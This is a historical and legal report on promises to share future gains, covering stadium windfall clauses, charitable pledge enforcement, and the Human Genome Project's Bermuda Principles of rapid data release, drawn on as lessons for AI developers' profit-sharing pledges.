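# Promises to Share Future Gains: Historical Precedents and Their Lessons for AI Developers

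## What a promise to share future gains consists of, and when it binds

A promise to share future gains is a commitment to give away part of some money, data or invention before the promiser has it. Geneticists have made such promises about DNA sequences, companies about profits and patents, and rich people about their fortunes. AI developers now make them too. OpenAI first capped its investors' returns in favor of a nonprofit and later replaced the cap with a foundation's stake in the business. Anthropic has a share fund, and its founders have made a pledge of their own. Nobody yet knows how the AI developers' promises will turn out, so this report examines what became of the earlier ones.

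An *advance commitment* is a promise to share a gain, made before the gain exists or before anyone knows its size. The gain can be of any size, but the promise is hardest to keep when the gain is a *windfall*, meaning one far larger than the normal return on the work or capital that produced it.

### The six parts of a commitment

A complete commitment specifies six things: the trigger (the event or level of gain at which the promise falls due), the amount, the recipient, the timing, who may change the terms, and what happens if the promiser does not pay. Most promises specify only some of these. A 2013 contract between the Minnesota Vikings, an American football team, and the public authority for the team's new stadium specifies nearly all of them. The lawyers Greenberg and Gavin reprint the relevant clause in an article on stadium deals. Taxpayers were paying about $498 million of the stadium's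 $1.087 billion cost. A new stadium usually makes its team more valuable, and the public side wanted a share of any quick profit.

A sale of more than half of the team triggers the payment. The owners owe 25 percent of whatever they receive above the price they paid if they sell by May 14, 2022, 15 percent if they sell in the next five years, and 10 percent in the five after that. They owe nothing after May 14, 2032. The money goes to the State of Minnesota and the city of Minneapolis in proportion to what each spent. Because this is a contract, neither side can alter it alone, and the authority can go to court if the team does not pay. Zygi Wilf and his partners bought the Vikings for $600 million in 2005, and Forbes valued the team at $2.2 billion in 2016, so a sale at that price in that year would have cost them $400 million.

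People who announce a pledge in a speech or a letter tend to name an amount and a cause but leave out the last two parts, the provisions on changes and breach. A promise is *revocable* if the promiser can withdraw or change it without anyone else's consent, and *binding* only if someone other than the promiser can enforce it. A pledge without those provisions will often be revocable and not binding, however solemn its wording.

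Gifts, taxes and negotiated contracts resemble promises to share future gains. A gift hands over something the giver already has, so the giver can't grow rich and reconsider before handing it over. The government sets the rate of a tax, whether or not the payer consents. In a negotiated contract, each side gives something in return for what it gets. A contract can also contain an advance commitment, as the Vikings' does, but it differs from a promise in what the promiser received for making that commitment.

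### Three cases at the edge

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies bind themselves to donate part of any enormous profit. One precedent it cites is Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that earned huge sums from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946 the company, worried that its profits would bring criticism and nationalization, offered the colonial government 100 million Belgian francs for social welfare in the colony (between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars, depending on the conversion method). According to Jonathan Helmreich's history *Gathering Rare Ores* (1986), the paper's source for this episode, the governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the company's profits.

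The company had reason to worry. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Proposition de loi réglementant l'exploitation des gisements de minerais uranifères* (March 1946), a bill, aimed to regulate the mining, possession and transport of uranium ore. In a State Department record from 1947, the American ambassador discussed Belgian nationalization plans and cited the view of Edgar Sengier, the head of Union Minière, that the Congo was already nationalized because the government owned the land.

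The colony turned down the gift of 100 million francs but soon imposed a tax on uranium. A decree of June 9, 1947, set a retroactive surtax of 60 francs per kilo, which rose to 85 francs in May 1948. At 60 francs, the tax would have raised 100 million francs on roughly 1,670 tonnes. The figures come from a Belgian memorandum of 1951, the State Department's *Statement of the Position of the Government of Belgium*, which describes the tax as a loss of legitimate profit for Union Minière's shareholders. According to the memorandum, the tax came so late because the governments had left the question open in 1944 to hide the ore's strategic importance. Secrecy had also prevented the gift. The memorandum adds that Belgium asked for any public announcement to present the extra revenue as a profit for the Congo, on the understanding that part of the colony's uranium money would pay for an atomic program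 in Belgium.

Union Minière offered to share its profits only after they had arrived, and under threat, so its offer was not an advance commitment. O'Keefe and colleagues can fairly cite it as a case of a firm offering to share a massive and unexpected profit, but it doesn't show whether a company that had promised the money in 1940 would have paid in 1946. Its more useful lesson is that recipients may have their own reasons for refusing. O'Keefe and colleagues think the reason in this case has weakened, because public companies now publish their accounts.

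Norway's oil fund doesn't meet the definition either, but for a different reason. The Government Pension Fund Global held more than $1 trillion by the time O'Keefe and colleagues cited it, and its managers describe it as a savings plan from which "both current and future generations get to benefit." But the Norwegian state owns the revenue and chose how to save it. No outside party received a promise, and a later parliament can change the rules. O'Keefe and colleagues also note that such funds are government initiatives and need not wait for profits to cross a threshold. Norway's fund is good evidence that an institution can look after a very large windfall for a long time, but it provides no evidence about whether private owners will hand over a windfall they have promised to others.

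Stadium deals come much closer. American sports lawyers already used the term "windfall clause" for provisions like the Vikings'. Greenberg and Gavin collect several other teams' versions, and the Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 43.99N RCW* (2023) contains one for the Seattle Seahawks, another football team.

| Team | Public's share on a sale | Share of what | When the promise lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
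| Minnesota Vikings | 25%, then 15%, then 10% | Gain over the owners' purchase price | May 14, 2032 |
| Minnesota Twins | 18%, falling by 1.8 points a year | Whole sale price | Ten years after construction began |
| Miami Marlins | 70% in the first year, falling to 5% | Profit | After nine years |
| St. Louis Cardinals | 12% to 16%, shrinking by a ninth each year | Cash proceeds above a $180 million base | Nine years from January 2005 |
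| Seattle Mariners | 20%, up to $20 million | Profit after an 8% yearly return on the owners' capital | End of the lease |
| Seattle Seahawks | 10% | Whole sale price | 25 years after the state issued the bonds |

These are clearly advance commitments, because the owners agreed to share a gain that did not yet exist. But they were also getting something in return. Ted Mondale, the Minnesota governor's stadium negotiator, spoke like an investor when he told legislators that the state "would get a buyback if there was a windfall." The stadium cases therefore provide little evidence about generosity. They are useful on drafting, because lawyers on both sides had to define "a share of the gain" in writing, and their definitions differ widely. A percentage of profit is much easier to dispute than a percentage of the whole price, since somebody has to decide which costs to subtract. The Mariners'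 lease subtracts an 8 percent compound return for the owners before the public gets anything, which isolates something very like a windfall in the sense above. It then caps the public's take at $20 million, so once the cap is reached, the public's fraction shrinks as the windfall grows.

Almost all the clauses also weaken over time. Greenberg and Gavin explain that they are meant to stop owners from cashing out quickly. An owner who waits long enough keeps the whole gain, and sports teams have tended to gain most of their value slowly.

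### Cheap to make, expensive to keep

Suppose two founders each promise to give half of their company to charity. Ana promises in the week she registers the business, when the shares are worth nothing. Ben waits until his company is worth $10 billion.

Ben's promise costs him $5 billion, and he knows this when he makes it. The cost of Ana's promise is harder to estimate. If her company has one chance in a thousand of reaching $10 billion and otherwise fails, the expected cost is half of $10 billion divided by a thousand, or $5 million, and none of it is due for years. She may well get more than that back immediately, in goodwill and in employees who like the idea of working for her. If the company does reach $10 billion, Ana owes $5 billion, as much as Ben, because of a decision that felt like giving up almost nothing. By then she also has investors, colleagues who hold shares, and competitors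 who made no such promise. Even if she was sincere at the start, she may begin looking for another way to interpret what she said.

O'Keefe and colleagues found in Facebook's filings that the company granted Mark Zuckerberg stock options under a 2005 plan at an exercise price of six cents a share. That was the shares' market value, so the options were worth zero on paper. He used them to buy 60 million shares in 2012 and another 60 million in 2013, for pre-tax gains of about $2.04 billion and $3.30 billion. If he had promised half of those gains at the outset, the promise would have cost nothing under the accounting of the day and about $2.7 billion when it fell due.

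This is an argument for asking early, since Ana is much easier to persuade than Ben. Some experimental evidence supports it. Christian Kellner and colleagues reported in 2019 that people commit more when asked in advance to "give if you win" than they donate after a win. O'Keefe and colleagues count this in favor of advance promises by companies, but concede that studies of individuals may not apply to firms. A larger promise leads to a larger gift only if the winner pays, though. Ana's pledge also reveals less about her than Ben's does about him, because she had no winnings in front of her to give up. When a promise is easy to get, whether it is kept depends more on what will hold the winner to it later.

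### What makes a promise binding, and who can sue

The most familiar device is a contract, and the counterparty is the one who can sue. Jeffrey Loria, who bought the Miami Marlins baseball team for $158.5 million in 2002, agreed in 2009 to share the profit from any sale in return for nearly $500 million of public money for a ballpark. He sold the team in 2017 for $1.2 billion, by which time the public's share had fallen to 5 percent. According to the Miami Herald's *After court fight with Loria and Jeter, Miami-Dade wins millions from Marlins*, he said that he owed nothing, largely because he and his partners had subtracted their tax bills from the profit. Miami-Dade County sued. The parties reached a tentative settlement of $4.2 million, and the final figure was $5.5 million, according to NBC Sports' *Former Marlins owner to reimburse government $5.5 million*. A column in Miami Today made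 a simpler calculation. The team was worth $250 million before the stadium, so the gain was $950 million and 5 percent of it was $47.5 million. The county received about 12 percent of that amount.

Miami-Dade had a signed contract, lawyers and a court willing to hear its case, but the contract's definition of profit worked against it. The Cardinals' agreement has a related weakness. The team calculates what it owes, and its figure becomes final unless a public body objects within 30 days, in which case the dispute can go to arbitration. When some owners sold minority stakes, the team reported, perhaps correctly, that there were no ballpark-related profits to share. A contract also leaves enforcement to those who signed it. Miami-Dade could sue or settle for a small sum, and a taxpayer who disliked the settlement would not ordinarily have had a claim under the contract.

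Charitable pledges are a harder case, because American courts generally enforce a promise only if there was *consideration*, something given or promised in exchange, and donors usually ask for nothing in return. In June 1921 Mary Yates Johnston of Jamestown, New York, signed a pledge to give Allegheny College $5,000 from her estate thirty days after her death. She wrote on the back that the gift should be a memorial fund in her name for students preparing for the ministry. She paid $1,000 early, in December 1923, but told the college seven months later that she would not honor the pledge. After she died, the college sued her executor, a bank, for the rest.

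The college lost in the lower courts but won in New York's highest court. Chief Judge Cardozo (1927), in *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank of Jamestown*, held that Johnston's gift was part of an exchange. Johnston wanted a memorial, and by accepting her $1,000 the college took on an implied duty to keep her name attached to the fund. That return promise, though small, counted as consideration. Cardozo also discussed *promissory estoppel*, under which a court enforces a promise because someone reasonably relied on it. He wrote that New York's courts had already accepted it as a substitute for consideration for charitable pledges, but he did not need it to decide the case. Judge Kellogg, dissenting with one colleague, saw no reason to "strain ourselves to make it, not a gift, but a trade." On Kellogg's reading, Johnston had expressed a wish about the name and bargained for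 nothing. Even if she had made an offer, it asked for an act that the college never performed, and it lapsed when she died.

Kellogg has the more natural reading of the document, I would guess most non-lawyers would say, and Cardozo the result that most charities need.

Reliance can also be hard to prove, since a charity that receives a pledge often carries on as before. One opinion in a later New York case, *I & I Holding Corp. v. Gainsburg*, objected that a hospital claiming to have relied on a pledge had shown only that it went on with its general work. Section 90(2) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's 1981 summary of American contract law, makes a charitable subscription binding without proof that the promise led anyone to act. But the Restatement is not a statute. It has force only where a state's courts adopt it, and not all have.

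Normally, the charity that received a pledge is the party that can sue to enforce it. State attorneys general supervise charities and can act when trustees misuse a charity's assets, but a member of the public who would have benefited usually has no standing, the right to bring a case. Allegheny College could sue because Johnston had named it and it had accepted her money on her terms. A founder who tells a newspaper that half of her fortune will go to humanity has not named anyone who could sue.

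A funder can also make the promise a condition of its funding. If the grant is a contract, the funder can sue, but it often doesn't need to because it can withhold the next payment. Withholding payment works well while the promiser still wants the money, but poorly after the last payment. Washington State dealt with this by writing the Seahawks' 10 percent into the law that paid for the stadium and making the obligation last 25 years.

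The last device is to hand over the asset itself. If Ana gives a charity half of her shares in the first week, she has no promise left to break. The charity keeps the shares as they go from worthless to worth $5 billion, and Ana cannot take them back. If the company cheats the charity, it can sue as a shareholder, and if the charity's own directors misuse the shares, the attorney general can step in. However, Ana may still choose who sits on the charity's board, and the company may issue new shares that dilute the charity's stake, so the strength of the transfer depends on how independent the people who receive it are.

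### Five ways a promise can end

A promise is *kept* if the recipient gets the promised amount at roughly the promised time, even if the promiser was unwilling. Johnston tried to withdraw, but the court held her estate to the full $5,000. A promise is *kept in letter only* if the promiser satisfies the wording, or a settlement over the wording, but the recipient gets far less than the promise had led people to expect, as with Loria's $5.5 million. It is *rewritten* if the terms change before payment but some form of sharing survives. The questions then are who agreed to the change and whether it left the recipient worse off. A promise is *abandoned* if the promiser withdraws or ignores it and puts nothing in its place.

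Some promises are *never triggered*, because the event that would make them fall due does not happen in time. This can be luck, as when a company that pledged its profits never makes any, or the result of waiting until the promise expires. Under Washington's law, a sale of a majority of the Seahawks within the 25 years would have sent a tenth of the gross price to the state's school fund, or to the upkeep of the stadium if the state had already paid off the debt. While the team's chair was still denying any plan to sell, The Spokesman-Review identified the expiry date, May 2, 2024, as the one to watch. A trust held the team after the death of its owner, Paul Allen, although league rules require an individual to be in control. The league tolerated this until the deadline had passed, according to The Spokesman-Review's later summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The sale closed on September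 3, 2026, at a record $9.612 billion, according to Field Level Media's *Seahawks officially complete sale to Khosla family* (2026). Ten percent would have been about $961 million. The proceeds are to go to charity under a pledge that Allen signed in 2010, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NFL owners vote to approve sale of Seattle Seahawks to Vinod Khosla*.

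## The Human Genome Project's rule of daily data release

The Human Genome Project was a publicly funded effort that ran from 1990 to 2003 and produced a reference sequence of the roughly three billion chemical letters, or *bases*, in human DNA. In 1996 its leaders adopted the *Bermuda Principles*, which called on the project's laboratories to put new human sequence on the internet quickly, preferably within a day, for anyone to use free of charge. This obligation recurred daily, whereas a stadium clause falls due once, when the owner sells the team. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) is the fullest history of the rule and draws on meeting transcripts, participants' handwritten notes and about thirty interviews.

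### What a laboratory gave up

These laboratories were funded by grants and had no profits to share, but they gave up a period of exclusive access to their own data. Biologists normally kept their data to themselves until they published a paper. That head start mattered a great deal in human genetics, because finding a single disease gene could take ten years and the team that found it first took the credit. Francis Collins, who later ran the genome program at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), was searching for the Huntington's disease gene at the time. He remembered being "taken aback" when a prospective collaborator told him that everybody would have to get the data immediately.

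A laboratory that released its sequence immediately also gave up some chances to patent it, more in some countries than in others.

When the scientists met in Bermuda, 99 percent of the human genome still needed sequencing. They were promising data they did not yet have, and in most cases they could not know which stretches would be valuable. In that respect they were like Ana, the founder who gives away half of her company in its first week.

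### Worms, and a six-month limit

The habit of fast release came from research on a worm. Sydney Brenner, a biologist in Cambridge, England, chose the nematode *C. elegans* in 1965 as an animal simple enough to understand completely. The laboratories that joined him divided the work by anatomical system and shared their findings through workshops and a newsletter, the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*. In 1983 John Sulston, one of Brenner's colleagues, began a physical map of the worm's genome, a chart showing the positions of thousands of overlapping pieces of DNA. He sent out the map as he built it, at first on magnetic tape because the computer network was too slow. He shared it early because one or two laboratories could make the map, but only the whole community of worm biologists could connect its pieces to known genes.

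Sulston's main partner was Robert Waterston at Washington University in St. Louis. In 1989 their team taped the nearly finished map to a wall at a conference. James Watson, then head of the NIH's genome program, saw it and decided that the human project should copy the worm biologists' methods, including how they shared data.

The two American agencies paying for the project, the NIH and the Department of Energy, started with a much milder rule than daily release. In December 1992 their joint committee approved guidelines under which scientists would release data and materials within six months of generating them. The text, printed in Human Genome News as *NIH, DOE Guidelines Encourage Sharing of Data, Resources* (1993), explains that investigators needed time to check their data and to "gain some scientific advantage" from their effort, and that some inventions might need patents. To enforce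 the guidelines, the agencies required applicants to describe their sharing plans, made those plans a condition of the grant, and reviewed compliance before paying for another year.

Sulston and Waterston were already releasing data faster than that. From 1992 they released each piece of worm sequence as soon as they had finished it, but they held back unfinished sequence because it contained too many errors. Then the laboratory of Phil Green, a computational biologist, produced better software. One program assembled the short fragments read by a sequencing machine into longer stretches, and another scored how trustworthy each base was. In February 1994 Sulston's and Waterston's laboratories offered rough data to worm biologists who asked for it, and by the end of the year they were posting it online daily. In late 1995 they applied for an NIH grant to sequence human DNA and promised to post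 that data daily too.

Data sharing was easy to start in worm research because, as Maxson Jones and colleagues point out, there was no billion-dollar market for products based on nematode genes. Nobody knew whether the practice would continue in human genetics, where companies were paying for the same kind of data.

### The terms agreed in Bermuda

About fifty scientists and officials met at the Hamilton Princess Hotel in Bermuda from February 25 to 28, 1996. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity that funded Sulston's human sequencing, sponsored the meeting. In the last session, Waterston led the discussion while Sulston wrote the principles on a whiteboard.

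Laboratories were to release unfinished assemblies, which are stretches of sequence that software has pieced together from overlapping fragments, automatically and "preferably daily" on their own websites. This applied to assemblies longer than one kilobase (1,000 bases), the shortest length that Sulston and Waterston thought likely to be accurate. Laboratories were to submit finished sequence, which people had checked and annotated, to the public databases immediately. Both kinds of data would be in the public domain.

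The official text is less strict than the whiteboard. The Human Genome Organisation (HUGO), an international body of geneticists, published it, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data* reproduces it. The text calls for release "as soon as possible" and says only that release would be daily "in some centres." It also says that legal constraints might make the principles hard for some centers to follow. Mark Guyer, an NIH official, wrote after the meeting that weekly release might be enough.

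Later changes made the rule firmer in some places and easier in others.

| Date | Data covered | Speed | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1992 | Maps and sequence | Six months | NIH and Department of Energy grantees |
| February 1996 | Human assemblies over 1 kilobase | As soon as possible, preferably daily | Large human sequencing centers |
| April 1997 | Assemblies of 2 kilobases or more | 24 hours | The NIH's large-scale sequencing grantees |
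| 1998 | The same, for the mouse and then the project's other species | 24 hours | The project's sequencing centers |
| December 2000 | Raw machine readings | Weekly | The NIH's large-scale sequencing grantees |

At the 1997 meeting, also in Bermuda, the participants agreed that finished sequence should contain no more than one error in 10,000 bases. The change in 2000 came with a concession that gave the sequencers back a small part of the head start they had given up. According to NHGRI (2003), the NIH's National Human Genome Research Institute worried that such early release would deprive scientists of the chance to publish their own work, so it let them attach a notice to the raw readings. Under the notice, anyone could use the data for any purpose except publishing a complete genome assembly or other large-scale analysis before the laboratory that produced the data did.

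### The case against releasing data overnight

Maynard Olson, a University of Washington geneticist who had mapped the yeast genome and pushed hard for human sequencing to begin, opposed the rule. He favored open access and had no intention of patenting sequences, so money does not explain his opposition. He said later that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to work out whether the machine was running properly or whether the technician had "any idea what he or she was doing." He also disliked that release was compulsory, and complained to Waterston that people had turned a technical question into a moral one. He declined invitations to all three Bermuda meetings, according to the archive record for the *2012 28 February Maynard Olson interview* (2013).

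Craig Venter and Mark Adams, who ran a nonprofit sequencing institute in Maryland, argued in *Science* later in 1996 that scientists should be cautious about releasing results that neither outside reviewers nor the laboratory itself had thoroughly checked. They objected to imposing nightly release on every laboratory, including those without the staff and software of the biggest ones, but did not object to centers choosing it for themselves.

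Some people at the Bermuda meeting had similar doubts. One said that colleagues were uncomfortable with "baring their soul on a nightly basis," since everybody would see whatever had gone wrong in the past two weeks. Another asked what harm there would be in taking an extra week to finish a piece properly. The groups mapping the mouse and human genomes already followed a slower schedule. They had just cut their delay in releasing data from 90 days to 30, which left time to fix the worst errors.

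Sulston and his colleague David Bentley replied that the nightly data was a *prerelease*, which people could use or ignore, and that it did not affect the quality of the finished product. Their institute, the Sanger Centre, labeled the files as incomplete and possibly misidentified, and warned that people used them at their own risk. Academic and commercial groups had already used rough sequence that the Sanger Centre and St. Louis had released from the region around *BRCA2*, a gene linked to breast cancer.

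The labels respond well to the fear that rough data would mislead people, but less well to Olson, who objected partly to being forced. The worm biologists also did not show that release had to be daily. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that the project seldom if ever needed daily release to reach the goals people gave for it, and that other kinds of early sharing could have worked.

### Was the vote unanimous?

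At the end of the 1996 meeting somebody asked for a show of hands. The official report records that all participants voted for the principles "on a personal basis." Six weeks later NHGRI (1996) described the result as a "unanimous resolution" in its own policy. (The institute was then still called the National Center for Human Genome Research.)

Several people involved later doubted this. Michael Morgan, who hosted the meeting for the Wellcome Trust, remembered "voices *au contraire*." Olson, who wasn't there, did not believe that even a majority had been in favor. Collins's notes contain both "endorsed unanimously" and "I think we agreed," but the second phrase comes from a discussion before the final session, so it is weaker evidence of dissent than it looks.

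Wellcome Collection's *First international strategy meeting on human genome sequencing* lists both Venter and Adams among those attending, but within months they were arguing in print against applying the rule to everyone. Sulston, Waterston and the organizers recalled that Venter left early. Another scientist, Michael Ashburner, insisted that Venter stayed to the end, and Venter could not remember. They may have voted for something they opposed, or one or both may not have voted.

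The transcript also suggests that some of the support was reluctant. One participant told Sulston and Waterston, "The two of you are powerful enough that I'm basically won over." The German, French and Japanese delegates could not commit their countries without going home to consult their funding agencies. Probably few or no hands went up against the principles, but not all of the fifty people there freely committed to them.

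### What made the rule hold

The show of hands at the hotel had no legal force, and Collins recalled that most people in the room had no authority to make decisions for their funders. Yet within two years all the main funders had accepted the rule, at least nominally.

The funders enforced the rule mainly through their grants. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust paid for about 90 percent of the project's human sequencing. The Trust made the principles a condition of its human sequencing grants in 1996. On April 9 of that year, NHGRI made rapid release a condition of its new pilot grants, and in April 1997 it specified 24 hours. The pilot grants ran for two years, with a third year dependent on performance, so the funders had leverage because they still controlled future payments.

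Daily release also let others see which centers were complying. A laboratory might hide a missed deadline for a private report, but anyone with an internet connection could look at a center's website and count the bases. Elbert Branscomb, who ran the Department of Energy's sequencing institute, called this "punishment by public humiliation." At later meetings, the centers had to present how much sequence they had produced alongside how much they had predicted. Waterston recalled that data did not count toward the reference genome if it "wasn't out there."

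To avoid duplicating work, each center announced on a shared website which regions of the genome it meant to sequence. Rules agreed in 1997 tied these claims to data release. A claim lasted at most one year, and a center could claim only about three times as much sequence as it had released in the year before. A center that produced 10 million bases but kept half of them private for a short-term advantage could therefore reserve about 15 million instead of 30 million, and a competitor could claim the rest.

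Scientists who did not comply also faced the threat of exclusion. Some participants in 1996 asked whether funders should end the grants of scientists who seriously defaulted. Morgan said that if laggards "didn't play ball," the big sequencing centers "would just roll over them." The threat was credible because the NIH and the Wellcome Trust could have sequenced the whole genome without anyone else, as *Sharing Data to Build a Medical Information Commons* (Cook-Deegan, Ankeny and Maxson Jones, 2017) notes.

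Each laboratory also benefited from complying, because it gave up exclusive use of its own sequence but gained access to everyone else's. It could see what laboratories working on neighboring stretches of the chromosome had done, avoid repeating their work, and find mistakes where two stretches overlapped. This exchange worked only if the other laboratories released their data too. Branscomb recalled that some American political support for the principles depended at first on getting foreign governments to comply.

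The daily schedule probably helped too, though this is an inference, not something the participants said. Ana's whole bill arrives at once, whereas a sequencing center gave up one day's output at a time, often through an automatic process, and most days' output contained nothing anyone would have fought over.

### Blocking patents without banning them

The scientists in Bermuda also wanted to stop patents on DNA sequences whose function was unknown. In 1991 Venter, then at the NIH, and his colleagues announced that they had sequenced short fragments of genes active in the human brain. The NIH applied for patents on the fragments and on the full-length gene copies they came from, although nobody knew what most of the genes did. The patent office rejected the applications in 1992 and the NIH later abandoned them, but by then several companies were trying the same thing. In mid-1996 private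 firms were filing applications on DNA sequences at unprecedented rates, according to Human Genome News' *Industry Moves DNA Patenting Forward* (1996). Critics feared that anyone who wanted to study many genes at once would need permission from dozens of patent owners.

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 made it hard for the NIH to adopt the obvious remedy, which was to forbid its grantees to patent raw sequence. The law gives universities, other nonprofits and small businesses the first right to patent what they invent with federal research money. An agency can restrict that right only by formally finding that exceptional circumstances exist.

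NHGRI's policy of April 1996 went as far as the law comfortably allowed. The institute said that in its opinion raw human sequence, without further biological information, had no demonstrated specific use and was therefore "inappropriate material for patent filing." It acknowledged that grantees were free to seek patents if further experiments revealed a use, but said it would monitor them for attempts to patent large blocks of sequence. If this approach failed, the NIH would consider a finding of exceptional circumstances for future grants. The NIH never made such a finding, but the grantees seem to have refrained from patenting raw sequence anyway.

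Daily release had much of the same effect as a ban on patenting the sequence, and it applied even to companies that had never taken NIH money. A patent office grants a patent only on something new and not obvious, judged against the *prior art*, meaning everything already public. If a center posted a stretch of sequence on Monday night, a company that isolated the same stretch on Wednesday could no longer claim the bare sequence as its discovery. Speed mattered because each week of delay was another week in which a company could claim the sequence first.

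Daily release was only a narrow obstacle to patenting, at least in the United States. A company that worked out what a gene did could still patent a drug or diagnostic test based on it, and American law gave inventors a year after publication to file. The project's own laboratories later produced plenty of patents on genetic material, and many supporters of the principles welcomed this. Olson remarked that if the aim had been to prevent gene patents, the sequencing strategy was the worst possible one, because the centers were not targeting genes first.

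People outside the field often missed the distinction. In March 2000 Bill Clinton and Tony Blair issued a joint statement in favor of releasing raw genome data quickly. Investors took it as an attack on all gene patents, partly because the White House press secretary had also misunderstood it, and biotechnology shares fell steeply.

### Exceptions for Germany, Japan and France

Europe and many other places had no one-year grace period for filing a patent after publication, so once a sequence was public, even a scientist who had properly worked out a gene's function might be unable to patent it. Daily release therefore put German and French laboratories at a greater disadvantage than American ones, and their governments had funded genome research partly in the hope of new products.

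The German research ministry had agreed to give eight drug and chemical companies an early look at the German project's data in return for funding a patenting and licensing agency. Scientists could keep new data confidential for up to six months, after which the companies had three months of privileged access before the data became public. In March 1997 Collins and Aristides Patrinos, his counterpart at the Department of Energy, wrote to the ministry that if the restrictions continued, Germany was "by definition" not taking part in the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing consortium, threatened to turn down a grant of nearly 20 million marks (about $12 million) unless he could publish at once. The ministry called a summit in Bonn that May and invited the leading Americans and Britons, but none of them came.

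By the 1998 meeting the ministry had agreed to exempt the human sequencing consortium from its policy, but the other German genome laboratories remained under it until 2004. In 2013 the ministry said it could not trace any patent directly to the companies' privileged access.

In Japan, scientists had up to three months to report finished sequence to a government agency, which could then spend about another three months checking it. In March 1998 Collins, Patrinos and Morgan sent a stern letter to a senior biologist who ran none of the sequencing. The agency never adopted a new rule, but Yoshiyuki Sakaki, who led Japan's largest sequencing effort, described a "non-written agreement" that let his group release data like the other members of the consortium. Two other Japanese teams finished their grants under the original terms.

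France's national sequencing center, Genoscope, avoided a confrontation by releasing the human sequence it produced in-house. It would not promise the same for joint projects with outside laboratories, but none of those involved human DNA at the time. Its director, Jean Weissenbach, said that daily release was never formal policy and that it was "easier to just follow the rules." China had to accept daily release to join the project in 1999.

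Only Germany changed a written policy, and it did so for one group of laboratories. Otherwise, national officials mostly left their written rules in place but declined to apply them to the scientists sequencing the human genome. This let the scientists follow the daily release rule without forcing any government to concede. It also made the arrangements depend on continued goodwill, since a later official could have enforced the national rules.

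### How often the data really came out daily

Sequencing centers followed the daily release rule less often than its reputation would suggest. In January 1996, a month before the Bermuda meeting, St. Louis was posting its rough data nightly, but the Sanger Centre, the largest sequencing center in the world, was posting weekly. According to the report of the 1997 meeting, technical problems meant that some centers released data as rarely as once a quarter. Similar problems continued into 1998. Some directors never attempted daily release and put their data out as fast as they thought sensible. Olson, who had wanted time to check the data, remembered technicians getting sick and computers breaking down while the principles described a "platonic world" of smoothly flowing sequence.

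Daily release became more practical in 1999, when the project concentrated its human sequencing in five large centers. By then it also had a new political use, because a private company, Celera Genomics, was racing to sequence the genome on more restrictive terms. The evidence on compliance comes mostly from meeting reports and interviews, so it can establish that delays happened more reliably than it can measure them.

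The genome laboratories often missed the daily deadline for releasing data, by days or months, but the public still got the human reference sequence it had been promised, free to all, in 2003, two years ahead of the original target. A recipient would much prefer this kind of failure to that of Jeffrey Loria, who kept only the letter of his promise to Miami-Dade.

### Did the scientists bind themselves?

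Sulston and Waterston would very likely have kept releasing their data even if the vote in Bermuda had gone the other way. They were posting rough worm sequence before anyone required it, and in their own application for funding to sequence human DNA, they promised to do the same.

It is harder to say that the other laboratories gave up their head start freely. The NIH had named the winners of its pilot grants in January 1996 but had not yet begun to pay them, so several laboratory heads considered the principles in front of the officials who were about to fund their work. Six weeks later those officials made rapid release a condition of the grants, which gave away the laboratories' head start rather than the NIH's own. A scientist who disagreed could decline the money, but hardly anyone else was paying for human sequencing on that scale without wanting some control over the data.

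The scientists seem to have known the difference between a pledge and a rule. At the third Bermuda meeting, in 1998, they voted "as individual scientists" to extend immediate release to every organism. *Statement on the Rapid Release of Genomic DNA Sequence* (Guyer, 1998) added that the statement was not binding on any funding agency. In Germany and Japan, the scientists wanted to release their data, but their own funders were the obstacle. Rosenthal risked a large grant to do it, and his ministry yielded only under pressure from foreign funders.

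The Bermuda Principles are best understood as a promise by a few people that two rich funders turned into a condition for everyone else. The yeast genome project gives some idea of what might have happened without the funders. Its scientists had a long tradition of sharing strains and techniques, and Olson usually showed his maps to collaborators before publishing them. But some of the sequence reached the project's database later than colleagues who studied worms would have liked. Olson saw nothing improper in this and told *Science* in 1992 that the project was following "standard scientific practice" as long as the data was available at publication.

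## How companies shared or sold genome data

Companies also sequenced human DNA in the 1990s. Most planned to sell what they found, but a few paid to give it away. None depended on the grants that required public laboratories to follow the Bermuda Principles, so their record gives a better idea of what companies will share when no funder can require them to.

### Why Merck bought data for everyone

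Craig Venter's laboratory at the NIH had sequenced fragments of active human genes. In 1992 he left to run a nonprofit institute, whose financial backers also set up a company, Human Genome Sciences, to make products from the institute's results. Another company, Incyte, built a competing collection of gene sequences.

*Intellectual Property Issues in Genomics* (Eisenberg, 1996) reports that both companies charged heavily for access. The drug company SmithKline Beecham agreed to pay Human Genome Sciences $125 million over three years for exclusive access, plus royalties. Incyte sold nonexclusive access to any company that would pay, and Upjohn and Pfizer each agreed to payments of $20 million to $25 million, part of which bought Incyte stock. University scientists could search parts of the Human Genome Sciences collection if they gave the company first claim on any resulting product, but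 scientists at other drug companies could not use the collection. *Misguided Expectations?* (Hoke) reports that this exclusion angered Merck and prompted it to sponsor a largely duplicate project with public results.

Merck announced the project, the Merck Gene Index, in September 1994. It paid Robert Waterston's laboratory in St. Louis, already known for sharing its worm data, to sequence human gene fragments and deposit them in a public database within 48 hours. Maxson Jones and colleagues report that the laboratory had released about 163,000 sequences by August 1995. Merck had told the trade newsletter BioWorld to expect 300,000 in 18 months. The index eventually far exceeded the promised total, with more than 800,000 sequences by 1998, according to Merges's *A New Dynamism in the Public Domain* (2004).

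The 48-hour deadline had a legal purpose as well as a scientific one. Cook-Deegan and colleagues explain that because a nonprofit arm of Merck was paying, the company had to show that it had no privileged access to the data.

All this cost Merck less than $10 million, a fraction of what Pfizer had agreed to pay for a subscription. The cost was low partly because Merck was acting as a public benefactor. The St. Louis laboratory already had taxpayer-funded equipment, and other suppliers charged Merck very little for materials that would have been expensive for a private database.

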